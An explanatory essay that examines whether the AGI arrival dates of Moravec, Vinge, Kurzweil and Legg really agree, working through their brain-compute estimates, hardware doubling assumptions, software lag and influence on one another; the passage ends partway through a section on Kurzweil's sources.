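# Do the late-2020s AGI dates of Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg confirm one another?

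## What exactly did the four forecasters predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people typically can. Four of the best-known guesses at its arrival date came from Hans Moravec in 1988, Vernor Vinge in 1993, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Shane Legg in 2009. Readers now tend to quote the four together because they all seem to fall between 2028 and 2030, about twenty to forty years after they were made. How strongly this agreement supports those dates depends on whether the four men were forecasting the same thing and whether each reached his date separately.

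Moravec is a roboticist who worked for decades at Carnegie Mellon University on robots that navigate by sight. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Kurzweil is an inventor known for early reading machines and speech recognition, and he later joined Google. Legg was a researcher at University College London when he made his forecast, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year.

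### The terms

All four paid close attention to computer speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. Legg used FLOPS, arithmetic operations per second. The two units are not strictly interchangeable, but when computers double in speed every year or two, a twofold error in converting between them moves a forecast by only a year or two.

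A brain-compute estimate is an estimate of the number of operations per second a computer would need to match what a human brain does. Moravec's best-known one is 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Hardware parity is the moment when a computer of a stated price reaches that estimate. The choice of price can move the date by some twenty years. Moravec reckoned in 1988 that, if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

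This trend is usually called Moore's law. According to Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore noted in the mid-1960s that the density of transistors on a chip was doubling every 12 months, and a decade later he revised the figure to about 24 months. AI forecasters use the name more loosely, for the exponential growth of computing power per dollar.

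Two forecasts are independent when their errors are unrelated, so learning that one is wrong gives you no evidence about whether the other is. Two travellers who set their watches by the same station clock will agree on the time even if the clock is wrong.

### The dates as published

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave dates for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) is an annual blog review of his own predictions. The most convenient source for Kurzweil's date is his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, which looks back over his earlier books.

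Moravec's dates are scattered across several sources. He summed up his 1988 book *Mind Children* in the preface to its successor, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), and Kirkus Reviews quoted the opening sentence of *Mind Children* when it came out. Newer dates appear in a journal paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), and in a 1999 magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*.

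| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | "Humanlike performance" in $10,000 computers | In forty years, so about 2028 | Date for affordable hardware |
| Moravec, in Kirkus Reviews | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | Within fifty years, so by 2038 | Deadline |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Range; he would be surprised by a date outside it |
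| Moravec | 1998 | 100 million MIPS in home computers | Before 2030 | Date for affordable hardware |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Single year |
| Moravec | 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities | By 2040 | Deadline |
| Legg | 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Probability distribution |
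| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Three points on a distribution |

### Limits, single years and averages

Vinge's 2030 is the end of a range. In 1993 he wrote that he believed the event would occur during the next thirty years, which means by 2023. He then mentioned the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. The middle of that range falls in 2017 or 2018. Vinge never named a most likely year, so citing him for 2030 treats the end of his range as his prediction.

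He also said the event might never happen. If single neurons computed far more than most people believed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before anything "woke up".

Kurzweil did name a year, 2029. The jacket of his 2024 book credits the prediction to both *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but in the text he says he made it in 1999 and repeated it in 2005. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) confirms that he made it before the second book, because it records the bet he made on 2029 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

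Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. A machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil considers much harder to meet than those of other versions. His original 1999 prediction was more hedged than people remember. In its scenario for 2029, computers routinely pass apparently valid forms of the test, but people still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity.

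Kurzweil gives a separate date, 2045, for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence. Vinge used the same word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence by any route. Their "Singularity" dates are at least fifteen years apart, and their forecasts agree only if we use Kurzweil's other date.

Legg's forecast is a probability distribution over years. For ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. At the end of 2009 he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically and got a mode of about 2025, an expected value of 2028, and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The mode is the most likely year. The expected value, or mean, is the average of all the possible years weighted by probability, so a tail of late dates makes it later. Legg explained that the probability he assigned to the 2030s had moved his expected value past 2025,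 and that he had not become more pessimistic.

The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is what most people want from a forecast, and Legg did not give one in 2009. Anyone can work it out, though, because two years later he described his curve, with the same mode and mean, as log-normal. That means the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. If μ is the centre of that bell and σ its width, then

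mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

and it follows that median³ = mean² × mode. Start the clock at the end of 2009, so that the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18. Then 18² × 15 = 4,860, the cube root is 16.9, and the median falls at the very end of 2026, or 2027 in round numbers.

The reconstruction seems sound, because the narrowest span that holds 90% of this curve runs from 2018 to about 2037, very close to the range Legg gave. Only about one-sixth of the probability falls in 2028 through 2030, and more than half falls before 2028.

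In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg for his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, assuming no global catastrophe, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. In 2009, 2028 had been his mean, but now it was his median. His 2009 curve put a 10% chance on dates after about 2036, while his 2011 answer put the same chance on dates after 2050. Yet at the end of 2011 he said his prediction was unchanged, so perhaps none of these dates should be treated as precise to the decade.

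### Computing power or a mind?

The 2028 date attributed to Moravec comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote of human equivalence in forty years. Readers still disagree about whether he meant a thinking machine or just a computer fast enough to run one. His own later accounts differ. In the 1998 preface he called it a forecast of "humanlike performance", but Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described it purely in terms of computing power, as 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. He thought that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines, so he probably found it natural to move from one description to the other.

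Moravec gave later dates for the minds themselves than for the hardware. He opened his 1988 book by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. In his 1998 journal paper he expected home computers to reach the necessary 100 million MIPS before 2030, but in the preface, also from 1998, he projected humanlike *competence* in thousand-dollar computers in forty years, or around 2038. The paper also compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover those peaks within another half century, or by the late 2040s.

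In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) gave 2040 for human-level machines and 2050 for machines that surpass us. The magazine article of the same year gives 2040 in the text, but the line under its title gives 2050 for robot brains that "start rivaling" human intelligence. In a review of Moravec's forecasts for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 he was allowing another 20 to 30 years to "close the gap".

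In short, Moravec predicted affordable hardware in the 2020s and machines that rival people sometime between the late 2030s and 2050. Only the hardware date is near 2028. In a post from the Foresight Institute, a think tank for emerging technologies, one writer quoted both Moravec and Kurzweil and asked about the gap between their dates: "So, are we looking at 2020 or 2040?"

### Comparing like with like

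The remembered agreement therefore comes from comparing different kinds of date, namely the end of a range (Vinge, 2030), a single year (Kurzweil, 2029), an average (Legg, 2028) and a hardware date (Moravec, about 2028). Rough central dates for a mind at or above the human level are 2017 or 2018 from the middle of Vinge's range, 2027 from Legg's curve, 2029 from Kurzweil, and 2038 to 2040 from Moravec, a spread of more than twenty years. This comparison is a little unfair to Vinge, who never endorsed his midpoint, and to Moravec, whose dates are deadlines, but using Vinge's 2023 instead still leaves a gap of fifteen years.

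The hardware predictions do not agree either. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, with the software for intelligence "largely mastered" by 2029. Moravec expected a computer at that price to match it some time before 2030. Their dates fall within a year or so of each other only if one compares Kurzweil's software date with Moravec's hardware date.

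The same outcome could also prove some of them right and not others. If a $1,000 computer runs at 100 trillion instructions per second by 2030 but nobody has worked out how to make it think, Moravec's hardware forecast will have come true and Kurzweil's forecast will have failed. If people working closely with computer networks become, as teams, clearly more intelligent than any human being, but no machine does so alone, Vinge's forecast will have come true, but there will be no AGI to support the other three. Networks and human-computer interfaces were two of Vinge's four routes, along with AI and biological enhancement of the brain, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI.

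A machine could also pass a test based on a long typed conversation in 2029 and still be unable to walk across a room. That would satisfy Kurzweil, who asked only for text, but it would fall short of Moravec's freely moving machine. Legg's prediction is the vaguest because his 2009 post gives no test for "roughly human level". He also predicted in that post that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

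The agreement still has some value despite these differences. In 1998 Moravec complained that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and suggested a few centuries instead. Compared with that, four forecasts that all point to the first half of the twenty-first century form a cluster, though a much looser one than "2028 to 2030" implies. How persuasive even this loose cluster is depends on how the four men arrived at their dates. They were reading some of the same books and thinking about the same curve of computing power, so their forecasts may not be independent.

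## How does an estimate of the brain become a date?

Moravec and Kurzweil got from the brain to a calendar year in the same way. They took a brain-compute estimate, looked up how many operations per second a fixed sum of money bought at the time, and counted the doublings that would close the gap. As a formula, the method is

date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ present power) + software lag

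The base-2 logarithm of a gap is the number of doublings needed to close it. Three doublings turn one into eight, so log₂(8) = 3. A millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings. The software lag is the time between hardware parity and programs that use the hardware as well as a brain does.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec based his brain estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is simple compared with the brain's, biologists can study it in living animals, and robotics researchers had already written vision programs that do something similar. He compared the retina with these programs to estimate how many computer instructions correspond to a given amount of nerve tissue.

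Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, goes through the steps. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports on its own patch of the image, signalling differences in light across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina gets through about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so

10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

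The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The first line is based on practical experience with vision programs. It is slightly imprecise, because Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, but a factor of two or three hardly matters here.

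The second line is much shakier. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, and that volume is the right thing to scale by. Moravec could also have scaled by the number of neurons. By his own figures the retina has 100 million and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would bring the brain estimate down to 10^12, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

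Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, raised this problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the published discussion that opens with Hanson (1998). He preferred neuron counts and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, although neuron counts give a smaller ratio and therefore a smaller brain estimate. His second calculation does give a higher estimate. He divided the cortex into 100 million columns of about 100 neurons, connected each column to 1% of the others, and allowed 100 signals a second along each link. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10^16 instructions per second.

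Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He accepted that the retina is atypical but did not know which way this biased his answer. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, which would make his figure for the brain too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, and if this ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, his figure is too low. Two years later he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

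### The chess check

Moravec tried to test his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Kasparov and Deep Blue played about equally well, so the estimate fits if Kasparov's brain is 1/30 as efficient at chess as it is at the things brains evolved to do. Moravec thought this plausible and counted the match as support for the retina calculation.

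This test could hardly have shown that the estimate was too low, because nobody has measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess. If the true requirement were 10^16, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be 1/3,000, which sounds no less plausible than 1/30. In the same paper, Moravec rated human arithmetic at under a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14, so brains can evidently be very inefficient at tasks they did not evolve for.

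At best, the chess match sets a rough lower limit on the brain estimate and no upper limit. A brain worth much less than 3 million MIPS would have to play chess more efficiently than the chess programs do, which seems unlikely because chess is such a recent human skill. This counts against the estimate of 1 million MIPS that comes from scaling by neurons.

Moravec's paper also uses memory as a check. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, and computers have kept roughly that ratio throughout their history. But the one byte is a guess ("lets say"), and he attributed the ratio in computers to people wanting machines that respond at a human pace.

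### Kurzweil's connections

Kurzweil counted connections. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, gave the brain 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs about 200 calculations a second, all at the same time:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

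Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. Both men assumed 100 billion neurons, so the difference comes entirely from how much computing they allowed for each one. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, and Kurzweil's to 200,000.

Moravec conceded that 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together, however the neurons do it. Kurzweil's figure covers the activity of every connection, as does Sandberg's at the level of columns, and those two figures are within a factor of two of each other. Which approach is right depends on how much of the brain's activity a program can skip and still get the same result, which nobody knew in the 1990s. Kurzweil later lowered his figure slightly. Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005)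 quotes him as saying that a "functional equivalent" of all the brain's regions requires 10^16.

### From operations to years

To see how the two-hundredfold disagreement affects the dates, we can start in 1998 with a personal computer of 100 MIPS, or 10^8 instructions per second. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives just over that for 1997. Moravec's requirement is a million times what the computer provides, which takes 19.9 doublings. Kurzweil's is 200 million times as much as the computer provides, which takes 27.6. The table gives the resulting dates of hardware parity to the nearest year, leaving out the software lag for now.

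| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

The factor of 200 between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain is 7.6 doublings. It puts their dates 7.6 years apart if computers double in power every 12 months, and about 11.5 years apart if they take 18. Changing the doubling time from 12 months to 18 can shift a date by more than this 200-fold disagreement does. It moves Moravec's date by ten years and Kurzweil's by fourteen, because it adds six months to each of the doublings still to come, 20 for Moravec and 28 for Kurzweil.

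The doubling time was also open to argument. According to Moravec, computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. A forecaster could extend the latest rate, use an older and slower one, or assume that the acceleration would continue. In 1998, Moravec published a date in the 2020s, which falls roughly between the 12-month and 18-month entries in his row.

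Kurzweil's 1992 column shows how much this choice matters. It uses the same brain estimate he was still using a decade later, 2 × 10^16, but puts hardware parity in 2012. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a special-purpose machine for simulating neurons that handled 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too slow. He then reasoned that the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each element both double every 18 months. Total power would then quadruple in that time, or double every nine months, so the 27 doublings needed would take only 20 years. If total power instead doubles every 18 months, the same machine and brain estimate give 2033.

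### Why large errors make small differences

Kurzweil used the logarithm to reassure critics. In *Information Technology Symposium* (Rothstein, Kurzweil and Weisberg, 2000), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that it would hardly matter, because being off by a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

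These numbers imply that computers double in power every ten or eleven months. If they double every 18 months instead, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 15 years, and a billionfold error shifts it by 45. Even so, as long as the trend holds, someone can be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about when the hardware arrives.

For the same reason, agreement between dates is weak evidence about the brain. Suppose two people estimate its computing power independently, then extend the same trend from the same starting point. If both dates fall in the 2020s, their brain estimates could still differ by a factor of a thousand with a 12-month doubling time, or a hundred with an 18-month one. A third person whose estimate was a hundred times too low would probably also get a date in the 2020s. The dates match mostly because of the trend, which the forecasters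 did not estimate separately. If computers get cheaper more slowly than expected, all the dates move later.

### Moravec's changing estimate

Moravec's career is a good test of this because he kept revising his brain estimate. He told the story in 2004, and readers can check his account against his earlier papers. The machine column matters as much as the brain column.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
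|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as he recalled it in 2004 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| 1976 essay | A million times a typical AI computer, so about 10^12 | $1 million | In ten years |
| Late 1970s, as he recalled it in 2004 | Not restated | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons labs | In about 20 years |
| 1988 book | 10^13 | $10,000 in his later accounts, $1,000 in the book | About 2020 or 2030; by 2030 |
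| 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 | In the 2020s |

In the 1970s, AI researchers worked on machines of about 1 MIPS. Moravec recalled making his first estimate by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. Intel had begun to put a whole computer on one chip, and he thought engineers might wire a million such chips together.

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) contains this calculation and an early version of the one from vision. For the switching count, Moravec took 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and compared them with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. For vision, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to million-point images, whereas a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one, making the visual system 1.6 million times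 faster. He cut this ratio to about 100,000 because he thought a flexible computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture, and used a ratio of a million for the whole brain.

The price in Moravec's essay does not match the one he remembered in 2004. When he wrote the essay, a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected a boom in cheap processors to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in the next five years, and he expected a further tenfold fall in the five years after that. Human equivalence would then have cost $1 million by 1986. The "few billion dollars" in his 2004 account is close to what the machine would have cost in 1976, before any of those price cuts, though he may have been recalling an earlier draft with a different plan. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent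 Machines and Our Future*, repeats the figures of a million dollars and ten years.

By the end of the decade Moravec could see that there would be no Apollo project for AI, and by the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer looked unlikely. So he based his later dates on when the machine would become cheap. If his 2004 account is right, a machine of 10^12 operations would have cost about $3 billion in 1984. His 1974 chart shows cost falling a hundredfold each decade. At that rate, it takes 32 years to bring the price down to $1,000 and another ten to raise the power from 10^12 to 10^14, which gives 2026. His change of mind about who would pay therefore explains about three-quarters of the forty years or so between his first date and his later ones.

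The increase from 10^13 to 10^14 came when he switched from scaling the retina by neuron count to scaling it by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. If he also went from a $10,000 machine to a $1,000 one, as he said in 2004, that would add another five years. His date should have slipped by a decade, but his chart of computer prices now included the 1990s, when power per dollar was doubling every year. With about 20 doublings to go, shortening each from 18 months to 12 brings the date forward ten years, which offsets the delay.

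The cancellation is less neat if we use the 1988 book, which already predicted a $1,000 computer by 2030. The faster trend then had only five years to make up, so his date should have moved earlier. Perhaps it did, slightly, from "by 2030" to "the 2020s". Moravec also did not rely on a single rate. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) combined the requirement of 10^13 with a slower trend, a thousandfold every twenty years, and predicted powerful enough hardware in "less than fifty years". At that rate, the desktop computers of the day, which he put at about a million operations per second, would reach the requirement in about 2038.

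Moravec's date was less robust than it looks. It held despite a tenfold change in his brain estimate because he revised another number at the same time, and the two effects happened to roughly cancel.

### The software lag

The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, which dampens errors in that estimate. The software lag has the least evidence behind it of any term, yet it is added directly to the date, so a ten-year error in the lag moves the predicted date of AI by ten years.

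The AI pioneer John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, raised this difficulty in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On this view, the date of human-level AI has little to do with hardware parity and could fall long before or after it.

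McCarthy also objected that if computers lacked only speed, a slow computer should still be able to see, but slowly. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that Moravec should therefore be able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision without waiting for faster machines.

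Moravec usually set the lag at or near zero because he thought programs keep pace with hardware. His main evidence was what he called the big freeze. From 1960 to 1990 computing became vastly cheaper, but AI laboratories moved from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available to a single AI program therefore stayed at about 1 MIPS, and progress was poor. After 1990 that power began to double every year, and soon computers were reading text and recognising speech, and robot vehicles were driving across country. Programs for reading printed text followed the hardware quite closely. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn new typefaces from examples.

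The economist Robin Hanson doubted that these examples were typical. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because those fields seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there is no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow processor speed. In the same discussion, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch listed some of these problems, such as representing complex knowledge and building up common sense, and called speed just one necessary condition.

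When Hanson pressed him, Moravec wrote down a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI requires 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20, when their workstations reach that speed. This is the date formula without a software term. Hanson had already noticed the odd consequence that firing researchers and spending their salaries on computers brings AI closer. If half of them go, it arrives in year 19, and if only ten remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, it arrives in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. That implies the discoveries take time of their own, which the model gives no way to estimate. He concluded only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances" and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme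 cases.

His deeper reason for optimism was evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a long series of small, useful steps, by his estimate in no more than 10^18 survival experiments, so engineers should be able to do the same by trial and error, and faster. His 2000 article tries to measure how much faster by comparing the memory of large computers since 1940 with the largest nervous systems of the past 570 million years. It finds that computer memory grew as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years.

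This makes it plausible that a path exists, but does not show when it will end. Moravec admitted that matching one bit of memory to one neuron was arbitrary. By that measure, ordinary computers were due to reach the human level of 100 billion bits within five years, by about 2005. His timetables for robots are no firmer. In 1991 he allotted a decade each to simple robots, robots that learn, robots that imagine and robots that reason, with the last stage in the 2030s, about when the hardware would be ready. By 1999 he was leaving ten years or more between cheap hardware and machines that rival people, but he had no calculation for that gap like the one for the retina.

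Kurzweil took the software problem more seriously, at least in his writing. In a 1992 column, he warned that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", because organisation matters at least as much. He expected to find the right organisation by copying the brain. Scanners would map how its regions connect, researchers would turn the maps into mathematical models, and engineers would run the models on computers. By the early 2000s he could point to some successes. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) described how Lloyd Watts had modelled about fifteen regions of the human auditory system in software, which performed very similarly to human listeners in hearing tests.

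He then applied the same reasoning to software as to hardware. He argued that scanning and knowledge of the brain were both improving exponentially, so a detailed model would exist within 25 years. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about the same time, Kurzweil expected the hardware in about twenty years and the software within thirty, and called this a conservative scenario. For hardware he knew where computers stood and had at least a rough target, 2 × 10^16, but nobody knew how much brain data the software would need, or whether having the data would bring understanding. Without a target, a rate of growth gives no date, however steady it is. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a similar criticism of his 2005 book, saying that its argument suggests software will develop fast in some sense, but that Kurzweil never measures this progress in years or compares it with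 the progress of hardware.

The changes in Kurzweil's dates also suggest that he did not calculate the software lag. In 1999 he predicted the hardware for about 2020 and the Turing test for 2029, a lag of nine years. *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, lists the milestones from his 2001 essay and gives 2023 for the $1,000 brain. By 2005 that date was about 2020 again. The Turing test date stayed at 2029 throughout, so the lag went from nine years to six and back to nine. If he had estimated the lag separately, the Turing test date should have moved with the hardware date.

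Vinge and Legg gave their dates without a separate estimate of how many years the software would take. Vinge's 25-year range and Legg's probability curve leave room for software delays, but they don't separate the wait for faster computers from the wait for someone to work out what to run on them.

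## Who took what from whom, and what did each work out alone?

Moravec was the first of the four to turn a comparison of brains and computers into a date. In his 1976 article on intelligent machines, he traced the hope behind it to early computer scientists such as John von Neumann and Alan Turing. He added an estimate of the brain's computing power, drawn from his own work on robot vision, and a chart of what computing had cost over the years. Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all published later, so any of them could have taken his date from Moravec, directly or indirectly.

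A forecaster can borrow a date, a number, a method or a general belief from another, and what they borrow determines which errors they inherit. If Kurzweil had copied Moravec's figure for the brain, a mistake about the retina, on which Moravec based that figure, would have affected both forecasts. If Kurzweil took only the belief that computing gets cheaper exponentially, that mistake affects only Moravec's forecast, and the two forecasts fail together only if the price trend breaks.

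### Moravec and Vinge

Vinge's debt to Moravec is the clearest, because he acknowledged it in print. In the symposium text of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge cites Moravec's *Mind Children* twice. The first citation supports his remark that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. In the next sentence he bases his forecast "largely on this trend". So he took the method, or at least the hardware half of it, from the book.

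Vinge cites Moravec a second time in his account of "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. He reported that participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it, and another minority thought the gap might be vastly larger. The majority agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away.

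Vinge presented his essay in March 1993. His window of 2005 to 2030 runs from 12 to 37 years after that, which is Moravec's range of ten to forty years made two or three years shorter at each end. It also ends in the year by which Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain. Vinge never explained how he picked the two dates, and he may have simply put generous margins around his "next thirty years". Still, he knew Moravec's range when he wrote the essay and probably had it in mind.

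Vinge came up with the idea of a singularity himself. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online discussion hosted by a science fiction channel, he recalled first using the term at a meeting of AI researchers in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He already expected a singularity when Moravec's *Mind Children* came out in 1988, so the book could have given him a timetable for it but not the idea itself.

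Vinge also made two additions to the forecast itself, one that makes the date later and one that makes it earlier. The first is that writing the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He did not say how much more powerful. If it had to be ten times as powerful, and power doubled every 18 months, the machines would arrive about five years after hardware matched the brain.

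Vinge's other addition is a list of four routes, three of which (networks, human-computer interfaces and biological enhancement) start from people who are already intelligent. He thought this an advantage over pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He reckoned that a researcher with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

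The software problem should have made Vinge's window later than Moravec's range for hardware, and the extra routes should have made it earlier, which is perhaps why the two ended up so close. The extra routes also make Vinge's forecast partly independent of Moravec's. The route through a network of clever people doesn't depend on an estimate of what the retina does, so an error in that estimate wouldn't affect this part of Vinge's case. But Vinge conceded that every route except the biological one depends "in large part" on better hardware. If the curve for the price of computing in *Mind Children* had flattened in 1995, most of his forecast would have failed too.

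### What Moravec took from Vinge

Moravec also took ideas from Vinge. His web pages at Carnegie Mellon include a copy of Vinge's essay, in a folder of material for the book Moravec was finishing in 1998. A few months later, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tried to express the idea mathematically.

He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. What happens next depends on who produces the knowledge:

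people alone, at a steady pace: dW/dt = 1, so V = e^t

computers alone, in proportion to their speed: dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t

both together: dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The first case is ordinary exponential growth, like Moore's law. In the other two, speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec considered the last case the most realistic. Long before t = 0, it is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law, because the computers' contribution is still tiny.

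Moravec then worried that V = e^W was too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed grows only in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential and the singularity disappears. If speed grows as the square of knowledge (V = W²), the solution is W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. He was surprised that the boundary lay between two such modest assumptions. Any power of W above the first produces a singularity.

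None of this yields a year. Moravec shifted and scaled every quantity to remove the constants, so t = 0 could be 2030 or 2300. He took from Vinge an account of how progress might run away once computers do the research, which bears more on what follows human-level AI than on when it arrives. The same is true of the debt to Moravec that Vinge acknowledged in the 2002 chat. He credited Moravec with observing that someone whose own intellect improves along with the machines would see no singularity at all. The two men plainly influenced each other, but the only documented influence on dates is Moravec's on Vinge.

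### Kurzweil's debts

Kurzweil was making his own forecasts soon after *Mind Children* appeared. In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a machine to pass the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070", as quoted by Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. Two years later, in his *Library Journal* column, he predicted that hardware would match the human brain in 2012. Neither date looks like one of Moravec's, and the column contains the count of neural connections that Kurzweil was still using a decade later. His estimate of the brain's computing power was therefore his own from the start, and it differed from Moravec's by a factor of about 200.

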